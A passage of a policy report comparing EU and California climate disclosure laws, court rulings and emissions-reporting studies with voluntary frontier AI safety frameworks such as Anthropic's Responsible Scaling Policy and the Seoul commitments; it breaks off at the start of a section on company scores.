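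Gregor (2026), in *Europe just simplified sustainability reporting*, argues that the dispute over how much companies report has distracted from whether anyone can trust their reports, and that the revised standards undermine that trust. The standards expect a report to give a fair picture of the company, and the Commission's text now states more clearly that a company achieves this by applying the standards. A company could use that wording to defend a report that follows the rules but gives readers the wrong impression. But the Commission still requires the report as a whole to be fair, and auditors still have to check that it is.

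The cutbacks also affected companies unequally. A listed company with 700 employees was in the first wave, so it had to assess its effects on the world, set up systems to collect the data, pay an auditor and publish a report in 2025. Its government can choose to excuse it from reporting on 2025 and 2026, and from 2027 it is out of scope. A privately owned company of the same size was in the second wave. It got a delay and then an exemption, so it never had to report. If it had started preparing early, it would have wasted much of what it spent.

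Companies that remain in scope have a milder version of this problem. Those in the first wave will have published two or three reports under the 2023 standards before they must switch to the new ones. Some of their work will carry over, and the new standards should be cheaper. Still, the companies that waited did best financially, and other companies may remember that when they next face a reporting law with a long lead time.

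### The duty to carry out a climate plan

The change with the closest parallel in AI was to a different law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024. It requires very large companies to look for and address harm to people and the environment in their operations and supply chains. Article 22 also covered climate transition plans, in which a company sets out how it will change its business as the economy moves away from fossil fuels. According to Baker McKenzie's *The CS3D's obligation on climate change* (2024), companies would have to "adopt and put into effect" a plan aimed at making their business compatible with limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

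The CSRD asks companies only to disclose a transition plan or explain why they have none, according to the Chancery Lane Project, a group that drafts climate clauses for contracts. Suppose a steelmaker publishes a plan to replace its two coal-fired furnaces by 2032, then drops it because steel prices have fallen. The CSRD requires the company to report accurately on what it plans and what it has done. Article 22 would also have required it to act on a plan. The consultancy Brunswick Group described this as a move from a duty to disclose plans to a duty to change strategy.

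An early version of Omnibus I would have kept the duty to adopt a plan but removed the words "put into effect". A group of legal academics objected in a statement that appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU legal academics express concern about the weakening of Article 22 CSDDD*. They argued that member states would fail in their legal obligation to regulate corporate emissions, that national rules would diverge, and that companies' transition would be more disorderly and expensive. They also warned that companies could face more liability if they disclosed plans without carrying them out. Investors and customers could sue a company over a published plan that it then ignored.

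In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an opinion on what states must do about climate change. *The Omnibus I Negotiations in light of the ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2025), by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, argued that removing Article 22 or weakening it at all would breach the obligations of the EU and its members. The court's opinion is advisory, so it does not by itself oblige the EU to keep any particular law.

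Lawmakers went further than the version the academics had opposed and deleted Article 22 altogether. They called the duty disproportionate, mainly because of the administrative burden on companies and supervisory authorities, and said it could create legal uncertainty. They kept the core of the due diligence directive but restricted it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, postponed it to July 2029, removed its EU-wide rules on civil liability, and required companies to do less to search for harm and consult the people affected. Article 22 had not yet begun to apply, so there is no record of whether a legal duty makes companies keep to their climate plans.

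The CSRD still includes the duty to disclose a transition plan. The Commission strengthened it slightly by requiring companies to disclose when their plan's targets are incompatible with 1.5 °C. The steelmaker can therefore choose a weaker target, or abandon its furnace project, as long as it reports accurately.

California's SB 53 requires a large AI developer to comply with its own safety framework, which is much closer to Article 22 than to the CSRD. But under Article 22 the EU fixed the goal at 1.5 °C and left companies to work out how to reach it, whereas an AI developer sets its own risk thresholds and can change them.

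The EU's reasons for repeal apply only in part to SB 53. Administrative burden is a weaker objection because SB 53 covers a few very large developers, but legal uncertainty is a more serious one. An official who wants to penalize a developer has to show that it broke its framework, which is hard when the framework is full of phrases like "appropriate safeguards".

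## What do California's climate disclosure laws require, and what have the courts left standing?

California enacted two climate disclosure laws on 7 October 2023, five months before the SEC adopted its narrower federal rule. They apply to large American companies that do business in California, including private companies and those with headquarters elsewhere. A federal appeals court has since blocked one of the laws and part of the other because the First Amendment limits what a state can make a company say.

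### What the two laws require

SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, requires a company to report its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions from 2026 and its Scope 3 emissions from 2027, using the GHG Protocol's accounting rules. SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, covers how climate change affects the company itself, and its content comes from the TCFD.

A furniture maker with $2 billion in annual revenue, for example, falls under both laws. SB 253 requires it to report emissions from the gas it burns to dry timber (Scope 1) and from the electricity its factories buy (Scope 2). As enacted, the law would also require it to report emissions from felling and shipping the timber and from disposing of old sofas (Scope 3). SB 261 would require the company to explain how forest fires or a future carbon tax might affect its finances, and what it is doing to prepare.

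| | SB 253 | SB 261 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | Above $1 billion | Above $500 million |
| Content | Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions | Climate-related financial risks |
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years |
| Where the report goes | To the state, for a public database | On the company's own website |
| First deadline | 10 November 2026, for Scopes 1 and 2 | 1 January 2026, blocked before it arrived |
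| Position after the November 2026 ruling | Scopes 1 and 2 in force, Scope 3 blocked | Blocked entirely |

The appeals court estimated that about 1,971 companies fall under SB 253 and about 2,675 under SB 261, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). In an earlier order, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California took the 1,971 figure from a report by Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies on climate and supports the laws.

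SB 253 also requires an independent check of the emissions figures. Legalfina's *Section § 38530*, a summary of the statute, describes limited assurance at first and a more rigorous level by 2030. The state's Air Resources Board can fine companies that do not comply, though good-faith errors in Scope 3 figures are exempt at first. Under SB 261, the board can seek penalties from a company that publishes no report or an inadequate one. As enacted, the laws cap fines at $500,000 a year for SB 253 and $50,000 a year for SB 261. The SB 253 cap is 0.05% of revenue for the smallest company that law covers, so a company that cared only about the fine might reasonably decide to pay it rather than comply.

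### How the first deadline moved to November 2026

SB 253 gave the Air Resources Board until January 2025 to write the detailed regulations. Lawmakers extended the deadline to July 2025, but the board did not approve a text until 26 February 2026.

The companies' own deadline also moved, first from 30 June 2026 to 10 August, a change the board announced at a workshop, as Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025) reported. The board then withdrew its regulation from the state office that reviews new rules to clarify parts of it. On 24 June 2026, it extended the deadline again, to 10 November. Linklaters' *California SB 253 CARB defers first year reporting deadline to November 10* says the board wanted companies to have more clarity about the final requirements before they reported. According to Terrascope's *SB 253 compliance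 roadmap*, the regulation took effect on 12 October, about four weeks before the new deadline.

The board made up for this by asking for very little in the first year. Mondaq's *CARB climate disclosure laws updates* reports that a company could submit emissions figures it already had, with no outside check. A company that was neither collecting data in December 2024 nor planning to could instead send the board a statement on its letterhead explaining why it was not reporting. The furniture maker might therefore have met the first deadline with a one-page letter. This was fair to companies that had waited for rules, but it will make the first reports incomplete and uneven in quality.

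According to Terrascope, the board had proposed to begin Scope 3 reporting in 2027 with five categories of emissions, including those from purchased goods and services.

### The lawsuit

In 2024 business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued to overturn both laws. They argued that the federal Clean Air Act overrode the laws and that California was regulating business outside its borders, but District Judge Otis Wright dismissed those claims. The groups' remaining claim was that the laws violated the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them.

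The business groups asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the government from enforcing a law while the lawsuit continues. To get one, challengers must show, among other things, that they are likely to win the case. Wright refused in August 2025, and the groups appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. They said in a motion, quoted in the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*, that the laws would force their members "to speak the State's preferred views on climate change".

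With the first SB 261 reports due on 1 January, the groups also applied to the Supreme Court for an emergency order. On 18 November 2025, the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 during the appeal and left SB 253 in force. The groups withdrew their Supreme Court application the same day. Skadden's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law* (2025) reproduces the Ninth Circuit's order, which is two sentences long and gives no reasons. Companies did not learn for almost a year why the court had treated the two laws differently.

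### Three tests for compelled speech

The judges first had to decide whether the reports were commercial speech. The Supreme Court has described this roughly as speech that proposes a business transaction or concerns only the economic interests of the speaker and the audience, such as an advertisement or a price label. The First Amendment protects it less than it protects political or personal expression. A court then applies one of three tests:

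- The *Zauderer* standard is the easiest for a government to meet. It comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. Under this standard, a state can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it offers, as long as the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome.
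- Intermediate scrutiny is the usual test for laws on commercial speech. The government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without burdening speech much more than necessary.
- Strict scrutiny generally applies when a law compels speech that is not commercial. The government needs a compelling interest, and the law must be narrowly tailored, so it fails if a less restrictive measure would work. Few laws survive this test.

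At the appeal hearing in January 2026, the Chamber argued that compelled commercial speech usually appears at the point of sale or in marketing, while these laws require a public report not tied to any particular sale. The state replied that the relevant transaction was investment, because investors, lenders and insurers use the reports to decide where to put their money and what to charge for risk. JD Supra's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* calls this the threshold question, and the answer to it largely decided the case.

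Judge Wright had accepted the state's view for both laws. He applied *Zauderer* to SB 253, whose disclosures he considered purely factual, and thought SB 261 would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit accepted the state's view only for disclosures of Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions.

### Why Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting likely passes

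Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who wrote for the majority, reasoned that these figures are facts about a company's own operations and that they bear on investment. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her as saying that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets". High emissions may be a sign of lower returns for an investor. Nguyen added that the law does not make companies accept blame for their emissions or endorse California's climate policies. A company that publishes its figures is still free to say that they do not matter.

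The majority therefore treated the figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It did not decide whether the easier *Zauderer* standard applied, since the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny anyway. The Ninth Circuit had done much the same with an Oregon law on drug prices, classing reports about the prices of particular drugs as commercial speech and leaving open which of the two tests applied. The drug industry's trade group, PhRMA (2026), later submitted that ruling to the Supreme Court.

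California offered three reasons for wanting the emissions figures. The majority agreed that the state had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate data and in reducing emissions. On the second, it credited studies that found emissions cuts of about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. The third reason was to counter misleading green advertising. According to Morrison Foerster, the court found no evidence that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. The court also said that a company does not necessarily deceive anyone by using green branding while lobbying against climate laws.

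The Chamber argued that the state could have covered only public companies or estimated the emissions itself. The majority rejected both arguments, because intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to choose the least burdensome method, and a lender to a private company may want the figures as much as a shareholder in a public one does.

### Why Scope 3 reporting likely fails

The court held that reports about Scope 3 emissions concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain" and are too loosely tied to the company's own operations and investors to count as commercial speech. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny.

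The court then considered whether the furniture maker could find its figures by collecting data from sawmills, shippers and retailers, or by estimating the emissions from industry averages. The judges thought neither method was accurate enough to justify compelling the company to report, when California could encourage voluntary reports or publish its own estimates. The option of state estimates had not been enough to defeat Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting, but strict scrutiny gives such alternatives much more weight. The court also said California had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

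It also found the connection between Scope 3 emissions and investment decisions "too attenuated", which is harder to accept as a general statement. The ISSB writes its standards for investors and requires Scope 3 figures wherever they are material. Most of a carmaker's emissions come from the fuel its customers burn, and a higher fuel tax could hurt its sales directly. But SB 253 requires Scope 3 figures from every company it covers, including those whose investors have no use for them. A narrower law, limited to material emissions, would have been easier to defend under strict scrutiny, although it would still have relied on estimates and other companies' records.

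### Why SB 261 likely fails entirely

All three judges agreed that the challengers would probably defeat SB 261. The majority wrote that the law requires companies to disclose, among other things, "subjective ideological assessments". To describe its climate risks, the furniture maker would have to predict whether governments will tax carbon, whether anyone will sue it, and whether its reputation will suffer. It would also have to say how climate change should affect its business model and plans. The court considered these value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, which the company would have to express within a framework the state chose.

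SB 261 therefore also had to pass strict scrutiny. The court said California could have offered incentives for voluntary reports or circulated what companies already disclose. If the state wanted lower emissions, it could have regulated them directly.

The court's reasoning fits some parts of the TCFD's template better than others. A company can state which board committee oversees climate risk without predicting anything or taking a political position. Describing how its strategy would hold up under different scenarios does require judgment, but so does much ordinary financial reporting. Federal securities rules already require public companies to describe the main risks to their business, which often include new laws and lawsuits. The court's distinction therefore depends on treating a company's climate risk as more a political subject than a financial one.

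The court blocked the climate risk report required by SB 261, which follows the TCFD most closely, but left the requirement to report emissions figures in place. The TCFD's focus on financial risk had suited regulators elsewhere, but under the First Amendment it mattered more whether a company was reporting a fact or a judgment. That distinction may also matter for AI safety frameworks.

### The split and the reactions

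Stempel reports that Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked both laws. The panel was unanimous about SB 261 and the majority had already rejected Scope 3, so the judges disagreed in practice only about Scope 1 and Scope 2.

Daryl Joseffer, who heads the Chamber's litigation center, called the ruling an "important victory" that stopped the "most onerous" requirements, and said the Chamber would seek permanent injunctions. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office defended the laws. Ceres, which had filed a brief supporting the state, reaffirmed its support for the laws the same day.

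### What remains undecided

The Ninth Circuit ruled only on what California may enforce while the lawsuit continues. It found that the challengers are likely to win on Scope 3 and SB 261 and unlikely to win on Scopes 1 and 2. Judge Wright has not yet decided whether either law is constitutional, and both sides can still bring him more evidence. California could, for instance, look for studies that connect Scope 3 reporting with lower emissions.

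Wright must also decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning that the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If it is not, he could block the whole law, including the Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports that were due the day after the ruling. California courts usually ask whether the remaining text can work by itself and whether lawmakers would have passed it without the invalid part. The state seems likely to meet the first test easily, because SB 253 was written to operate for a year without Scope 3 reports. The second is less certain, because Scope 3 is the largest category of emissions for many companies and the Chamber could argue that lawmakers would not have passed the law without it.

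The case may also face further review first. WilmerHale considers this likely because the panel was divided, and put the deadline for asking the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before a larger panel at around 23 November. The Dispute Index's account, updated that day, recorded no such petition. Either side could also ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

Even if the Scope 1 and Scope 2 duty survives, some companies may escape it. On 29 October 2026, the federal regulator of national banks wrote to the Air Resources Board to challenge the application of both laws to the banks it supervises. According to Eye on ESG, the regulator argued that the laws interfere with federal banking powers and supervision. Morrison Foerster expects that California lawmakers may propose legislation in 2027 similar to what they have lost.

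## Does mandatory climate reporting change what companies do?

Mandatory reporting probably lowers the emissions companies must report by about 7% or 8%. When the Ninth Circuit let California require Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures, it relied partly on studies that had found cuts of about that size. The evidence is less clear on how long the cuts last, whether companies' total emissions also fall, and whether written reports have the same effect as numerical ones.

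Most researchers estimate the effect of a reporting law by comparing the change in emissions at companies it covers with the change at similar companies it doesn't cover, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing only the covered companies' emissions before and after the law would mix its effect with those of fuel prices, recessions and new technology. Suppose British glassmakers emit 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year before a British reporting law and 88,000 afterward, a fall of 12%. French glassmakers, which the law doesn't cover, go from 200,000 tonnes to 192,000, a fall of 4%. The French fall is an estimate of what would have happened in Britain without the law, so the law's estimated effect is the other 8 percentage points. This works only if the two groups' emissions would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Researchers usually check whether they did so in the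 years before the law, but can't rule out that something else affected one group's emissions around the time the law took effect.

### Two studies that found cuts

A 2013 UK law required UK-incorporated companies listed on a major exchange to state their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies from other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. The emissions data for each company's factories came from the register of the EU's carbon market, where outside verifiers had checked the figures both before and after the law. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others'. Their emissions per unit of production cost fell by about 13%, so the companies had not simply produced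 less.

The result is a little surprising, because anyone could already look up a factory's emissions in the register. The law only saved readers from having to work out which factories each company owned and add up their emissions. More than two-thirds of the British companies also already reported voluntarily to CDP. Downar and colleagues found no significant change in the companies' gross margins, so the emissions cuts do not seem to have cost them much.

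But the two groups' emissions converged again after only about two years. Perhaps the law prompted British companies to make cuts that their competitors made later anyway. The sample is also small, and the estimates ranged from about 5% to 10% when the researchers used a shorter period before the law. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) put the effect of the same law at about 16%, but it relied on voluntarily reported emissions and outside estimates, which are less reliable than the carbon market's verified figures.

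The US Environmental Protection Agency's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covered individual industrial sites, most commonly those emitting at least 25,000 tonnes a year. Sites began measuring their emissions in 2010, and the agency published the first figures in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American sites with Canadian ones, many of which had reported publicly for years. After publication, the American sites' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian sites'. The main data cover only 2010 to 2013, but the result held when Tomar extended them to 2016, so the American cuts may have lasted longer than the British ones.

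Tomar also found signs that companies had made real changes. Their capital spending rose by 2.5% of assets relative to Canadian companies', which is consistent with buying more efficient equipment. The emissions cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, where production is hard to move abroad, so companies probably hadn't just relocated it. The EPA could impose penalties of up to $37,500 a day for failing to report or falsifying a report, but at the time of Tomar's study it had never taken enforcement action under the program.

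### Emissions outside the rule

A company can improve its published figures by moving emissions somewhere it does not have to report them, which economists call leakage. Suppose a utility must report emissions from its large power plant but not from its small one. If it burns cleaner fuel at the large plant and dirtier fuel at the small one, its reported emissions fall while its total emissions stay the same.

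*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) studied the power plants that Tomar had left out. From 2004 to 2018, plants that had to report under the EPA's program cut their emissions per megawatt-hour by about 7% relative to exempt plants. But at companies that owned both kinds, emissions per megawatt-hour at the exempt plants rose by 25% to 56% compared with exempt plants whose owners had no reporting plants. The paper found no significant fall across all of a company's plants combined.

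The size of that shift is very uncertain because only about 7% of the company-level observations come from companies without a reporting plant, a tiny comparison group. Falling natural gas prices could also explain the cuts at reporting plants, since those that burned coal or oil were more likely than exempt ones to switch fuels in the same years. Yang and colleagues reply that cheap gas would not affect plants differently on either side of an arbitrary reporting threshold. That would be a good answer if they had compared only plants near the threshold, but they compared plants of all sizes.

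Company-wide reporting makes this kind of leakage harder. California's SB 253 covers all of a company's Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, so a utility can't lower its reported total by moving emissions between its own plants. It could still sell its dirtiest plant or pay a contractor to do the work. Scope 3 reporting would capture some of those emissions. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites a CDP estimate that Scope 3 emissions average 11.4 times Scopes 1 and 2 combined. But even Scope 3 reporting may not prevent leakage, because requiring companies to disclose Scopes 1 and 3 also causes it in the theoretical model in *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*.

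Published figures can also improve while a company grows and emits more. If a company goes from 100 tonnes on $1 million of assets to 110 tonnes on $1.5 million, its emission intensity (here, emissions per dollar of assets) falls by 27% even though its emissions rise by 10%. *Under Pressure?* (Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap between intensity and total emissions among 1,454 American companies from 2007 to 2016. The study used company-wide Scope 1 emissions, including those from exempt and foreign sites. Companies with sites in the EPA's program improved their intensity by about 18.5% more than other companies did, but their total emissions fell by only about 15%, compared with 43% at the other companies.

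A 43% fall is hard to believe, and how the sample was built may explain part of it. The average company appears in fewer than six of the ten years, and the main model does not compare each company with its own past, so an influx of smaller companies could have lowered the average. The reporting companies were also mostly in oil and gas, utilities, materials and heavy industry, while many of the others were in technology, health care and consumer services. The study gives good reason to doubt that lower emissions intensity means lower total emissions, but it is weak evidence that reporting increased total emissions.

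| Study | Who had to report | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues | 24 listed UK companies | 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU | Emissions about 8% lower, fading after two years |
| Tomar | US industrial sites, excluding power plants | Canadian industrial sites | Emissions 7.9% lower |
| Yang and colleagues | US power plants | Exempt US power plants | Emissions per megawatt-hour about 7% lower, but no significant fall across whole companies |
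| Bauckloh and colleagues | US companies with sites in the EPA's program | US companies without such sites | Intensity about 18.5% better, but total emissions fell less |

### Who reports without being forced to

The effect of voluntary reporting is harder to measure because companies choose whether to report. A company that has already cut its emissions has good news to publish, and one with a poor record may want to improve its image. Bauckloh and colleagues review evidence for both explanations. Several studies found that companies with worse environmental records were more likely to report voluntarily, while others, specifically on climate, found that companies that disclosed more also performed better. One study found that companies using a popular set of voluntary guidelines took more measures to reduce carbon but did not improve their carbon performance.

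Companies can also choose what to put in a voluntary report. *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to analyze reports from companies that had declared support for the TCFD. It concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk and that the companies disclosed mainly the least material climate information. The TCFD's own count of disclosures could not have shown this because it did not measure quality.

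A legal duty to report seems to have some effect even on companies that already do so. Downar and colleagues cite evidence that British companies that already voluntarily reported their emissions to CDP cut them more after the 2013 law than similar companies the law did not cover. The difference was greater among high emitters. These companies had already measured and disclosed their emissions, so the law must have added something else, such as a standard format or a more prominent place in the annual report.

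After the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261, California announced that climate risk reports would be voluntary for the time being, and 145 companies still submitted one by April 2026. Dewey puts the number of companies the law would cover at over 4,000, which is higher than the court's figure and means that less than 4% reported. Dewey found that roughly half of the 145 appeared to be reporting their climate risks publicly for the first time, and that many of these were private or smaller American companies. These first-time reporters had presumably started preparing when they expected the reports to be compulsory, so the law seems to have produced some new reporting even though it has not taken effect.

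The reports had little substance. Nearly all the companies used the TCFD's format, and they listed risks such as wildfire, flooding, higher utility costs and changes in insurance. None quantified the possible financial impact or described any risk as financially material. Some explained what they were doing about the risks more fully than others. Compulsory reports might have been no better, since SB 261 lets companies leave gaps if they explain them.

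### What investors and lenders get

Most climate reporting laws are officially meant to inform investors, so their success should not be judged by emissions cuts alone. Mandatory reporting seems to lead to more information overall. Wang's *The Effect of Plant-level Mandatory Climate Disclosure on Firm-level Voluntary Environmental Disclosure* found that companies with plants in the EPA's program became 9.4% to 20.8% more likely to publish company-wide environmental data, which the program did not require. Bauckloh and colleagues also cite research that found more and better reporting under mandatory schemes such as the EU's carbon market.

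Lenders appear to use the information. *Carbon-information Opacity and Loan Price* (Dai, Gao and Xu, 2023) found that companies paid less to borrow once the EPA's program made their emissions easier to see, especially where carbon was a bigger risk to the business. Lower emissions did not explain the change. Companies that had already disclosed voluntarily benefited too, so lenders may have trusted the mandatory figures more than the voluntary ones.

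The effects on investors vary with the design of the rule. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2024) found that companies' shares became easier to trade after their countries made environmental, social and governance reporting mandatory. The effect was strongest where government institutions imposed the requirement and did not let companies explain why they had not reported instead of reporting, an option known as "comply or explain". This lends some support to the UK's decision to move beyond comply or explain, although easier trading does not show whether companies behave better.

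In a 2019 review of this research, which Yang and colleagues summarize, Christensen, Hail and Leuz argue that reporting mandates can change what companies do, because companies respond to pressure from people who read the reports. They also warn that mandates can do harm if companies try to manage the information they disclose. The utility that moves its emissions to an exempt plant is an example.

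### Why companies respond

A cut of 7% or 8% could have several explanations. Investors might avoid heavy emitters, or campaigners might shame them. Managers might see that competitors are doing better, or start to consider a figure they had never measured. To design a good reporting rule, lawmakers need to know which of these caused the cut, because each requires a different kind of report.

Comparison with peers is the explanation with the best evidence, mostly because of a delay in the EPA's publication schedule. During 2012, managers could see other sites' figures for 2010 but not yet for 2011. Tomar ranked sites by emissions per unit of output, compared with others in the same industry and state. Sites that ranked poorly on the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012, while a site's rank on the unpublished 2011 figures did not predict its cuts. If managers had been responding only to their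 own records, the newer figures should have mattered more. Emissions within each industry also became more alike, and companies that often looked up other companies' financial filings cut their emissions by about 7 percentage points more than companies that did not.

Tomar thinks fear of legislation gave managers a reason to care about the comparison. Cuts were about 5% larger at sites in states whose senators had voted for more climate bills. This is weaker evidence because those states differ from others in many ways.

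The evidence on investor pressure conflicts. Yang and colleagues found that, among plants that reported, those owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, made an additional cut of about 11%. They attribute this to shareholders, though large companies are also more visible to customers and politicians. Tomar found no clear difference in share prices between high and low emitters when the EPA published its figures, and the cuts were larger at sites whose owners were not listed on a stock exchange. Investors had shown little interest in the program from the start. Of the 766 letters the EPA received about the largest category of emissions it planned to cover, none came from investors.

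Investors may have mattered more in the UK. An earlier version of *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* attributed the British cuts to pressure from institutional investors, other stakeholders and competitors. It also found that share prices rose for companies that disclosed low emissions for their industry and fell for those that disclosed high ones. The British law had companies report a single emissions total in their annual reports, where shareholders would see it. The EPA instead published figures for each site, and Tomar spent 50 to 100 hours just classifying who ultimately owned the sites.

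Mandatory reporting could plausibly change what companies do by exposing them to public shaming, but this is mostly untested. Downar and colleagues call the British law a "pillory", but they did not separate public criticism from other kinds of pressure. In the American case, Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from customers or the general public. The greenhouse gas section of the EPA's detailed database received a little over 100,000 page views in seven and a half years, or fewer than 40 a day, though Tomar takes this as a sign of frequent use. The agency also offered a simpler map for the public, and the count excludes views of that map.

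Management attention alone does not seem to be enough to cut emissions. American sites started measuring their emissions and reporting them privately to the EPA in 2010, about two years before the public could see the figures. Tomar found no significant cut in that period. The test relied on estimates of the sites' 2008 and 2009 emissions, so it could have missed a small effect. Still, the result weakens the idea that companies will manage whatever they measure, and the case for any law under which they report only to a regulator.

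### Figures and text

All of these emissions cuts followed laws that made companies report a figure. Downar and colleagues point out that greenhouse gases are unusual among environmental and social topics because companies can measure them physically, sort them into agreed categories and have someone else check the result. A manager can therefore easily see when a competitor does better, which would be much harder to learn from descriptions of how each company's board oversees climate risk.

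Mine safety is a similar case. A 2010 American law required mining companies to include accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, although a regulator already published them. Downar and colleagues summarize research which found that mines owned by the affected companies then became safer. Readers can also count and compare accidents and citations.

There is much less evidence on whether requiring companies to publish text changes what they do. The closest case is a Chinese rule that made some listed companies publish general social responsibility reports. Downar and colleagues cite a study that found less wastewater and sulfur dioxide in the cities where those companies operated, and lower profits at the companies. But local residents and officials can notice dirty water and air without reading a report, so they may have been better placed to apply pressure than readers of a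 climate risk report would be. The British law of 2013 also required companies to write about environmental matters more broadly, and Downar and colleagues cannot rule out that this contributed to the 8% cut.

SB 261 would have been a cleaner test, because it requires some companies below SB 253's revenue threshold to report their climate risks but not their emissions. While the courts block it, nobody can observe whether a mandatory report of that kind changes what companies do. Frontier safety frameworks are also mostly text, so the 7% or 8% figure is a poor guide to what they would achieve if the law required them.

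## How did voluntary frontier safety frameworks arise, and did companies keep to them?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies to publish frontier safety frameworks, have since weakened their promises to hold back dangerous models. Many other companies promised governments that they would publish a framework but had not done so months after the deadline. This record is more direct evidence than the emissions studies of what developers do when no law applies.

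### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the policy was meant to deal with risks that do not exist when a company writes its policy but could emerge quickly. It did this with a conditional promise, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Such a promise is easy to keep while the dangerous models are years away and becomes harder to keep as they get closer.

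OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), credits competition for staff with spreading practices like these. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, employees played some of the role that investors played for the TCFD. But Amodei is judging his own company's strategy, and governments were also asking for frameworks.

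On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a common set of promises. The governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how the company chose them, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

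The Seoul text was the closest thing AI developers had to the TCFD's template, but it left the thresholds and format to each company. It also let companies change their approach if they published their reasons. Some supporters already expected laws to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the developer xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

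The number of signatories later rose to 20. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them had not published a framework by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. So probably at most 12 met the February deadline. Some of the eight arguably had no model near the frontier, but they had promised to publish anyway.

### How a threshold works

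Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 2026, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, which covers known weapons, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, a higher threshold for novel weapons, if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

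Anthropic's staff test each major model before release and judge whether it has crossed either threshold. The policy does not specify the tests or a passing score because, the company says, it cannot yet give that much detail in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had crossed the first threshold but not the second.

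Anthropic promises several safeguards for a model past the first threshold. Security controls protect the model's weights from theft. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, check conversations for dangerous content and block it. Outside researchers can earn rewards for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around these blocks. Trusted users can get exemptions from some blocks. Anthropic therefore released Fable 5.1 to the public with stricter safeguards and limited Mythos 5.1 to people and organizations it had vetted.

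Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They approve a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months, and decide whether its assessment is good enough to justify going ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Outside reviewers can criticize a Risk Report in public but cannot stop a release.

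### How the companies scored

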